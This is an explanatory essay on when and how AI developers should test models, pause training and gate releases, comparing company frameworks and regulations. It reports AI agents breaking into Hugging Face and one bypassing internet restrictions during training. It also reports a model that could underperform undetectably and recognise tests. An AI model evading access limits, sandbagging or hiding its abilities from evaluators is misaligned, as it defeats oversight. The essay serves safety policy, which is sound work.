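Version 2.2 also required staff to estimate informally, for each comprehensive assessment, how much test results would improve before the next round through further training and better techniques. Anthropic described these estimates as immature and hoped to make them reliable. Recording each estimate alongside the next round's result would have taken little effort and shown whether the estimates were improving.

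Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the fourfold trigger is gone. Under version 3.4, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each one covers all its publicly available models, and some internal ones, as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It also publishes an analysis of an individual model between reports in two cases:

- when it releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public
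- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose risks, from misalignment or from automating research, that significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public

An analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, can serve the same purpose.

A Risk Report covers more than a round of tests. Anthropic has to assess its safeguards as well as its models, explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and review whether its decisions to use models internally between reports still seem reasonable. This review is valuable because it makes the company revisit decisions it based on forecasts.

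The timing rules are weaker, though. An outsider with Anthropic's compute figures could have calculated when version 2.2 required a test, but nobody can calculate when a model becomes "significantly more capable", because the policy has no number for it. The 30-day publication deadline for an internal model also runs from when Anthropic makes its determination, not from when employees start using the model. If the company takes three months to make that determination, it can publish four months after the model went into use and still be on time.

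### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The other two companies also began by scheduling evaluations according to increases in effective compute. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for evaluations at every twofold increase or after a major algorithmic breakthrough.

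At 15-fold yearly growth, those rules would have required a test about every eight months at Google DeepMind, every six at Anthropic, and every three at OpenAI. At 30-fold growth, the intervals would have been a little over six months, five months, and two and a half months, respectively. These figures are again illustrations, and they leave out Google DeepMind's separate three-month clock, which would usually have required a test sooner.

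Neither company kept its number. In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google DeepMind committed to evaluating its most powerful models regularly, with alert levels meant to give warning before the next evaluation. OpenAI switched to events. Under its April 2025 framework, it evaluates:

- every new frontier model that it plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, including those that only its own staff use
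- existing models, if a change in how it offers them makes the earlier assessment out of date

One advantage of OpenAI's events is that outsiders can see many of them, such as a model's release. But for a model that stays inside the company, OpenAI has to decide whether the advance was substantial, which raises the same difficulty as Anthropic's wording.

One reason to drop the multiples was that they were hard to measure. Another was that a model can improve a lot with better tools or more time to reason, without additional training. Anthropic also argued in 2024 that specific methods may go out of date as research advances. But a company can update an outdated number. All three companies instead replaced their numbers with words, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a test is late.

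### Dates in European and American rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must fully assess a model's most serious risks before putting it on the European market. During development and afterwards, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they themselves define and justify. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model.

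The Code combines these triggers with dates. A developer files a Model Report with the EU's AI Office and must update it if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the developer will put a more capable one on the market within a month. It must also assess its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate.

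The Code also requires developers to forecast their progress. They divide each serious risk into tiers, usually by capability, and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and use forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This goes considerably further than the informal estimates in Anthropic's 2025 policy, because a regulator receives the forecasts.

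The estimate could also help to set evaluation dates. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office it expects to reach the next tier in 12 to 18 months, and six months later revises that to four to eight. The early end of the range has moved up by only two months, but it is now four months away. If the safeguards take five months to build, the developer may already be late, and its next six-monthly update would come after the early end of the range. The AI Office should ask for the next evaluation within weeks.

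California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The developer must also review its safety framework every year and publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

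SB 53's three-month default for reporting is useful, but the law requires a summary of *any* assessment, so a developer that has assessed nothing new may have little to send. The developer's own framework still largely determines when testing happens, since the schedule in SB 53 covers only when information reaches the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to review their safety frameworks yearly and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most such incidents. A trigger with a deadline as short as New York's works only if the developer has settled beforehand what counts as an incident and who decides whether one has occurred.

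The next table compares the rules. The last column shows each rule's default when a review is late or inconclusive, or the closest provision if the rule has no such default.

| Rule | Fixed interval | Trigger | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Three months | Fourfold effective compute | Pause training if safeguards are not ready |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Six months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold effective compute, or an executive's decision | Treat the threshold as crossed |
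| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Risk Report every three to six months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly more risk | None stated for a late report |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Three months of fine-tuning progress | Sixfold effective compute | Draw up a response plan at the alert level |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Regular", with no length given | Faster progress may lead to more tests | Draw up a response plan at the alert level |
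| OpenAI, 2023 | None | Twofold effective compute, or a major breakthrough | No release if risk stays above "medium" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None | New frontier model, major internal agent or changed conditions of use | No release of a "High" capability model without sufficient safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report update every six months, framework assessment every 12 | Points the developer defines, or reason to doubt the safety case | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
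| California, SB 53 | Internal-use summary every three months, yearly framework review | New or substantially modified model, or a serious incident | Three-month schedule applies unless the developer sets another |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yearly framework review | Serious incident, within 72 hours | State can seek fines |

Most of these rules state more clearly when a review should start than what happens if it doesn't. Anthropic's 2025 policy is the main exception, since failure to show that a model was safe had a definite consequence. A regulator would do more good by strengthening the consequences in the last column of the table than by shortening a six-month period to five.

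*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. On timing, the reviewers criticized Google DeepMind for leaving its safety buffer undefined.

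The complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot tell when an undefined buffer has become too small and more frequent tests are due. The percentages need more careful reading because they measure what companies wrote, and a company could score well for a clear schedule that it does not follow. They also go out of date quickly. Within three months of the rating, Anthropic had replaced its policy and dropped the compute trigger that the evaluation-frequency criterion rewards.

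### A six-month calendar on Anthropic's 2026 releases

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and its second, which had a coverage date of July 15, on August 14. This illustration assumes that Anthropic again takes the full six months and publishes its third report in mid-February 2027. The list of models may be incomplete.

| Period | Models Anthropic released or announced | First Risk Report to cover them |
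|---|---|---|
| After the February report, to July 15 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5 | August 2026 |
| July 16 to mid-November | Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.2 | February 2027 |

At least five models came out between the first Risk Report and the second one's coverage date, and at least five more came out in the four months after that date. Opus 5 was released on July 24, nine days after the coverage date and three weeks before the second report was published. The first Risk Report required to cover it would come 205 days after its release. If Anthropic published every three months instead, that gap would be 113 days, and only Mythos 5.2 would still be uncovered in mid-November.

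Anthropic still tested these models, since it publishes system cards and must analyse a significantly more capable model when it releases it. But they did not get the fuller review of the company's safeguards and past decisions. Anthropic aims to make its Risk Reports more thorough than its system cards.

The coverage date adds to the delay because it falls 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the information in the latest one can be seven months old just before the next appears. At METR's fastest doubling time, time horizons would grow 5.3-fold in seven months. Anthropic introduced the 30-day lag so that staff could write a thorough report without adding very recent changes at short notice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi comments that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. The objection is reasonable, but removing the lag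 would shorten the delay by only one month, while moving from six-monthly to quarterly reports would shorten it by three.

Internal models changed quickly as well. Anthropic's August report covered one that METR calls Model 2. The Indian Express reports that Model 3 finished training in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models as of July 15. METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time METR published the review on November 5, 113 days had passed and two newer models existed.

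METR found that the public version of the August report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A report can be on time and still give readers the wrong growth rate, which they most need to know to judge whether the next scheduled date is soon enough.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress changed status between reports. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the sequence. While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, it judged that this model had probably not met the threshold. A day later, it disclosed in another amendment that it had determined the threshold was met, based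 on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic's policy allows for this by counting the threshold as met if the company observes *or expects* the doubling. This is a sensible use of a forecast, since waiting to observe the doubling in a finished model would use up time needed for safeguards.

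Anthropic's reporting triggers do not cover a determination based on the general rate of progress. Both cases in which the company must publish between Risk Reports depend on a particular model, so such a determination would trigger a report only if one of the internal models also qualified. Five days before the filing, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on where the company stood against its policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The promise was voluntary and set no date. On November 10, the August report was 88 days old, so even a quarterly calendar would not yet have required another.

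A third trigger would close this gap. The company would publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that any capability threshold has been met or soon will be, whatever evidence the decision rests on. It would also need a deadline for deciding, so that the 30 days could not start late because nobody had made the decision. On the first of each month, it could record "yes", "no" or "unable to rule out" for every threshold, with its reasons.

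## Timing the start, checks and pauses of a training run

Many company and government rules take effect only when a developer finishes or releases a model, which is too late for some dangers. A thief can copy the weights of a half-trained model, and an unfinished model that can use a computer may do damage while it learns. A developer therefore also has to decide when a run may start, when to check it and when to stop it.

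Training usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing a vast amount of it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as fixing a program or finding a fact online, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. Models often use real tools, such as a web browser, in this second stage, so they can affect people outside the company long before release.

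### Before the run starts

Before pretraining, the developer has only a forecast of what the new model will be able to do, but it can measure how ready its own security and safeguards are. Readiness is the firmer evidence. The developer can hire people to try to steal the weights of its current model, or plant a rule-breaking agent to see whether its monitors notice. It needs the forecast to estimate how soon those protections will matter:

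earliest start = date the safeguards will be ready − shortest plausible time from start to threshold

Suppose better protection for the weights will be ready on March 1, and the new model could reach the capability threshold after two months of training at the earliest. The run can start on January 1. If the security work falls three weeks behind, the start moves to January 22. If the work is on time but the developer decides the model might need only one month, the start moves to February 1.

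The formula suits protections that staff can add during the run, but others have to be ready on the first day. For example, a developer that wants to keep dangerous material out of the training text must filter the text before the model learns from it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks, including the state of their security and monitoring, each time they begin to train it or use it internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the proposal and supports it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also wants such assessments but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. This worry is reasonable for a written judgement of overall risk, but it applies less to facts that an outsider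 can recheck, such as whether hired attackers reached the model's weights or which safeguards were working on the start date.

### Anthropic's postponed run

Amodei (2026) makes the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 30. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants the industry to slow down enough to proceed safely. He also announced a delay at his own company, Anthropic. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

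Press accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a pause in the release of its latest model. But the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay as moving the start of pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", and an Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, gives the same months. Anthropic therefore postponed the start of a run rather than pausing one in progress. The confusion probably arose because Amodei also mentioned holding back some releases and limiting the internal use of one model.

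Outsiders cannot easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches objects, nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The blog also reports that in its share prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month". This is some evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the prospectus can't show whether November was ever realistic. A company could set an ambitious start date, miss it for ordinary reasons and present the delay as caution.

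Anthropic also judges its own readiness. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, plans to add more than 100 others, and has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Those are signs of real effort, but the number of fixes is little guide to readiness without knowing how many problems remain and how serious they are.

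Anthropic could have answered both objections by giving an outside party its planned start date and a short list of readiness tests before it decided on the delay. That party could then have said in January whether the company had passed, even if the details had to stay secret.

### Testing while training continues

Because training continues while evaluators test a checkpoint, their results are always slightly out of date. Any rule for continuing the run has to allow for what the model learns in the meantime, just as the margin rule does over a longer timescale.

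In this illustration, the developer saves a checkpoint every two weeks, tests take one week, and the model's time horizon doubles every four weeks during the run. When one set of results arrives, the next is two weeks away. By then, the model will have trained for three weeks beyond the tested checkpoint, and its horizon will be 1.7 times as long. With a capability threshold of 16 hours, the developer can safely continue only if the checkpoint scored below 9.5 hours. If the tests might understate the model's ability by a factor of two, the limit falls to 4.8 hours.

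If a checkpoint scores above the limit, the developer can pause the run for a week, rather than end it, and test the newest checkpoint, which stays the same while evaluators work on it. Depending on the result, the developer can then continue, test more often or wait for safeguards.

A low checkpoint score early in a training run is weak evidence that the rest of the run is safe, though a high score is a good reason to stop. A model that has had only pretraining does not follow instructions reliably, so evaluators must give it some extra training before many tests make sense. Even then, it may do much worse than the finished model will.

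During reinforcement learning, the developer also needs a containment rule to pause any part of the run in which the model tries to get around the limits on its access, whatever its latest capability score. A model well below every capability threshold can still misuse the access it has been given.

Pausing loses little of the training already done, because the developer can resume from a checkpoint, but it may leave hardware idle. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, leaving them all idle wastes $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million over a two-week pause. If staff can move three quarters of the chips to other work, such as serving customers, the waste over those two weeks falls to about $17 million.

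Under the cost-loss rule, having that other work ready also makes a pause easier to justify. If continuing could cause $5 billion of harm and a pause would prevent it, the break-even probability is 1.3% with idle chips and 0.3% with most of them in use. A developer should therefore keep a list of jobs for its chips in case it has to stop a run at short notice. Agreeing months ahead to postpone a start costs even less, because staff have time to schedule other work.

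A delay can cost a developer more in lost earnings than in idle chips. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month until a rival's model replaced it on a fixed date. Finishing the model six weeks late would cost the developer about $280 million, even if it found other work for every chip.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on July 21 that its AI was responsible.

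On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28.

Less than a month later, OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to September 20, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it had said it would also pause other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.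 Days later, OpenAI also shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes pausing its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A developer could, for example, close an environment where a model practises hacking and keep one where it practises arithmetic. This leaves less hardware idle than pausing all training, but it works only if staff can tell which environments are dangerous.

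The next table gives the stated condition for going ahead in three of the year's delays.

| Delay | Condition for going ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest planned run, August | More evidence that its models behaved as intended | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Confidence that it had additional safeguards in place | No end date in its proposal of November 30 |
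| Anthropic's next pretraining run, November | Satisfaction with its safety and security progress | Start due in January 2027 at the earliest |

All three conditions depend on the company's own confidence, so an outsider could not have predicted when any of them would be met or shown that a company had restarted too early. A better condition would be passing a specific test. For example, OpenAI might have said it would resume once outside specialists had tried for two weeks to get an agent past its internet restrictions and failed. With a test like that, staff would also know what they have to fix.

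OpenAI's September pause also shows that pausing evaluations along with training can delay the tests that would show whether it is safe to restart. A developer should decide beforehand which tests may continue during a pause and how to run them safely. For instance, it might let evaluators test a suspect model on computers with no outside connection while all other use of the model stops.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also said that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. A company in that position may reasonably fear that its pause will help a less careful rival, which is the main argument for applying the same rules to all companies.

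### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

A developer can start using a model internally as soon as training ends, months before customers get it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June. A model used only internally can still write code, choose training data or help design safety tests for its successor. If the model has a hidden flaw, it may pass that flaw on to its successor before anyone has finished testing the original.

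The developer now has a finished model and can base a rule for internal use on the model's test results, its behavior in a small trial and whether the company's monitors can catch it misbehaving. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

The 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November adds a fixed minimum. It applies to any model that "advances the frontier", but work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and Diario TI reports that he also presented Anthropic's other voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

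He wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei explains that companies have used AI for years in mundane parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without any human involvement, and the successor might do the same. He calls this full recursive self-improvement and considers it dangerous. The waiting period is an attempt to draw a line between these two uses of AI.

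The wait wastes little computing time, because the chips can carry on with other work and the previous model can keep helping with research. But the developer loses the help that the new model would have given. If a developer finished a better model every month, a 60-to-90-day wait would keep its capabilities researchers two or three models behind the newest one. With a 14-day wait, they would have the newest model for about half of each month.

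A waiting-period rule needs a precise starting point. If the wait starts when training ends, staff might use a late checkpoint for research during the run and avoid most of the wait, so the rule should also cover checkpoints. Like a trigger for testing, it should require comparing each model with the last one that completed the process.

The exemption for safety work is harder to police because some of that work, such as a better method for finding a model's mistakes, can also make the model more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that the essay does not commit anyone to checking the 14 days or publishing a record of which jobs used the new model. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge which work qualifies. The company would then have to log every job that used the model and the job's purpose, which it can do automatically. The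 blog also applies one of Amodei's arguments for a law to the voluntary wait, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### How much a delay slows progress

The simplest estimate assumes that a delay moves all later progress back by the same number of days. The growth that the developer forgoes is then:

growth forgone = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

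The next table illustrates this with a doubling time of four months. The last column gives Lifland's estimates from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Delay | Growth forgone if everything moves back | AI Futures Project's median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every model | 1.08-fold | Full automation of AI research 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later |
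| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 1.27-fold | Dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait after every model | 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

For the waiting periods, the simple assumption roughly matches the estimated delay to the automation of AI research. The later milestone is delayed by more than the length of the wait, probably because each model is late to start helping develop its successor, and the lost time builds up from one model to the next. Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

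The two methods give very different estimates for the pretraining delay. A delay of two or three days would lose only 1% or 2% of growth, not 27%. The estimates differ because Anthropic postponed one run but did not stop its other research. Staff can keep improving their methods and training existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay, but the true effect would have to be many times larger than the estimate to approach six weeks.

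Nobody can yet check these estimates against events, and Lifland describes the estimates for the longer wait as medians of wide distributions. His organisation also favours a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does, so it has some reason to stress how little six weeks achieves. Still, the direction of the result seems right, because a company that delays one run while everything else continues will slow its overall progress by less than the length of the delay.

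Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay to everything would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. WPXI also reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the same delay would use up 12% to 23% of a lead that size. If Lifland is right about the effect on capabilities, the company would lose much less of its research lead than these figures suggest, although it may still lose sales by finishing a product late.

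Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but investors' reaction is not conclusive evidence of what the delay cost. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were also joining MSCI's global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy them.

The six-week delay can still be useful even if it hardly slows the arrival of dangerous abilities, because it gives staff more time to prepare protection for the new model's weights. But if better training gives an existing model the same dangerous ability in the meantime, its weights will need that protection on the original date. Anthropic should therefore base the deadline for its security work on the first model that might cross the threshold, even if that is not the postponed one.

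### Rules for the whole industry

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In the second essay, he considered two ways a government could bring this about. It could limit the computing power companies spend on AI research, or block the training and use of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei was open to both but preferred the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. Amodei suggested that a federal agency, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when to pause. According to Diario TI, he proposed no threshold values.

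OpenAI made a similar proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. Altman wrote separately that the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question would be monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

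This amounts to requiring a safety case partway through a model's development. The developer would have to make the case before training past the line, when the more capable model did not yet exist. The evidence would have to come from checkpoints, earlier models and a forecast, so the case would be weaker than one for a finished model. The developer could partly make up for this by promising to stop again after a small, stated amount of further training.

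NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests, and has decided to publish its own progress on this measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At a perplexity of 10, the model's prediction of the next piece of text is on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Perplexity suits scheduling because staff can compute it for every checkpoint with little compute, and it usually improves smoothly enough to forecast.

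Perplexity is a poor measure of some dangers. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text. For their scores to be comparable, companies would also have to use the same secret test text and adjust for the different ways their models divide text into pieces. Perplexity could help decide when to run other tests during pretraining, but a low-risk verdict should not depend on it. Tech Trenches adds that OpenAI proposed no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

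The AI Futures Project had published more detailed options in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four, and call them tentative:

- **A temporary pause.** The government would forbid improvements to frontier models, including internal ones. It could enforce this by making companies spend all their computing power on running models for customers. The project sees this as a stopgap.
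- **Shares of computing power.** Companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% on running models for outside users and 25% on safety research. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results of that research, so auditors would not need to argue about what counts as safety.
- **A limit on the models used for AI research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
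- **A maximum level of risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government might require it to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

Lifland and colleagues would generally introduce these options in order, using only one of the middle two. With the example shares, a company would have at most 5% of its computing power left for everything else, including training more capable models. That would be a drastic cut for any company that now spends much of its computing power on research.

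The nine-month age limit helps when forecasts are poor because it becomes stricter as progress speeds up, whereas fixed evaluation dates offer less protection. With a four-month doubling time, a nine-month-old model has a time horizon about a fifth as long as the newest model's. With an 89-day doubling time, it is about an eighth as long. The limit tightens without anyone having to notice the acceleration or agree on a new threshold. An auditor needs only the date each model finished training and a record of where the company used it.

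The maximum level of risk would be the best of the four if assessors could apply it well, because it would let a company proceed quickly when it had strong evidence of safety. Lifland and colleagues call it their best guess at the ideal system. But a limit of 1% a month allows an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year, which is not cautious, and assessors have no record of past catastrophes against which to check their estimates. The project also warns that officials could misuse a rule that depends so much on judgement.

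By December, Lifland opposed pacing based on safety cases for the time being and preferred limits on the computing power used for AI research. His main disagreements with Amodei are broader. He thinks making the risk very small probably requires international coordination, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate it. Given the current state of risk assessment, he also expects disputes whenever a government tries to block a model. He would still give governments that power because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks to the public. If he is right about risk assessment, a regulator could start with an age limit or a waiting period, which need only dates and records. It could then allow exceptions for safety cases once assessors had shown they could judge them consistently.

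## Turning repeated test results into a release decision

By the time a developer has a finished model, it has usually tested several checkpoints, repeated some tests and heard from outside evaluators. Some results will be reassuring and others alarming, so a developer that waits until then to decide which ones count can find support for almost any release date. Medical researchers faced the same problem in drug trials and dealt with much of it by deciding in advance when to look at the data and what would make them stop the trial.

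### Five looks at a drug trial

A typical trial compares patients who receive a new drug with patients who don't. The researchers calculate a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the drug had no effect. By convention, they claim an effect when the p-value is below 5%, so a useless drug looks effective in one trial out of 20.

Now suppose they check the data at five evenly spaced points and stop the first time the p-value falls below 5%. A useless drug will look effective about 14% of the time, because each check adds another chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive in five separate trials would be 23%, but it is lower here because successive checks of one trial share much of their data. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that this kind of repeated checking raised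 the false-positive rate above 8% with two checks and to about 11% with four.

Group-sequential designs keep the overall rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The table shows three well-known sets of thresholds for five looks, as *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes them. The first four O'Brien-Fleming values come from the standard formula, which divides a constant by the square root of the share of data collected.

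| Rule | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Peto | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4% |

Pocock's rule makes it easiest to stop early, but a p-value of 3% at the final look no longer counts as success. Under O'Brien-Fleming, only an extremely strong result can stop the trial at the first look, and the final threshold is close to the usual 5%.

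These rules assume that the looks happen on schedule. The statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this assumption with a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% allowance researchers can use by the time they have a given share of the data. A common version modelled on O'Brien-Fleming lets them use about 0.6 of the five percentage points by the time they have half the data, and a total of 2.8 by the time they have four fifths. They can then add or move a look, as long as they don't time it because the results seem promising.

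### When the worse error is a miss

An AI developer can't simply copy these thresholds, because they make it hard to announce a finding early. That helps prevent the approval of useless drugs, but a developer wants to know at once if a model can break into hospital networks. O'Brien-Fleming would require almost overwhelming evidence of that danger at the first look.

The developer can instead assume that the model is dangerous and ask whether the tests have shown otherwise. A false positive then means clearing a dangerous model. The developer can limit the chance of that error to, say, 5% across all its checks of the results, and assign very little of that 5% to the early checks. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy started from the same assumption but set no numerical limit.

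Researchers also make the opposite mistake of giving up on a trial the first time its results look unpromising. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that this made experiments much less likely to detect a real difference. A developer that stops testing at the first reassuring result will miss real dangers for the same reason. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* describes spending functions that set separate allowances for false positives and misses, which suits a developer that worries about both but considers one worse than the other.

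*Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes a procedure that Abraham Wald proposed in 1945, in which testing continues until the results cross one of two lines. If the true value lies between the lines, testing may never end, so a developer that uses such a rule needs a deadline for testing and a default decision in case the results are still inconclusive.

The comparison with medicine is also limited because a model keeps changing while it trains. Researchers can combine data from the first and last months of a drug trial because the drug stays the same throughout. A developer can pool repeated tests of one checkpoint, but a new checkpoint needs its own evidence.

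### Passing on the third try

In this illustration, a test catches a dangerous ability 80% of the time, and a developer runs it three times on a dangerous model. The model is released 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³) if one pass is enough for release, but only 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if one alarm is enough to block it. The rule for combining the three results therefore changes the risk of releasing the model about sixtyfold.

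Those figures apply when the errors are independent. Suppose instead that half of the test's misses happen because the model recognises tests and hides its ability, so that all three attempts miss it.

| Rule | Independent misses | Half of misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass is enough for release | 49% | 37% | 20% |
| One alarm is enough to block release | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |

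Shared errors make the lax rule look somewhat better and the strict rule much worse. When all misses are shared, three tests are worth no more than one. In the middle column, even a hundred repetitions would leave a 10% chance of missing the danger, because repeating a test doesn't help if it misses the same dangerous model every time.

Repeated tests could realistically share the same errors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected, though OpenAI stresses that this evidence came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The system card for a later version, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. The developer therefore learns more from a different kind of test than from another run of the same one. For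 example, experts might attack a real system with the model's help, or an outside team might train the model further to try to draw out its abilities.

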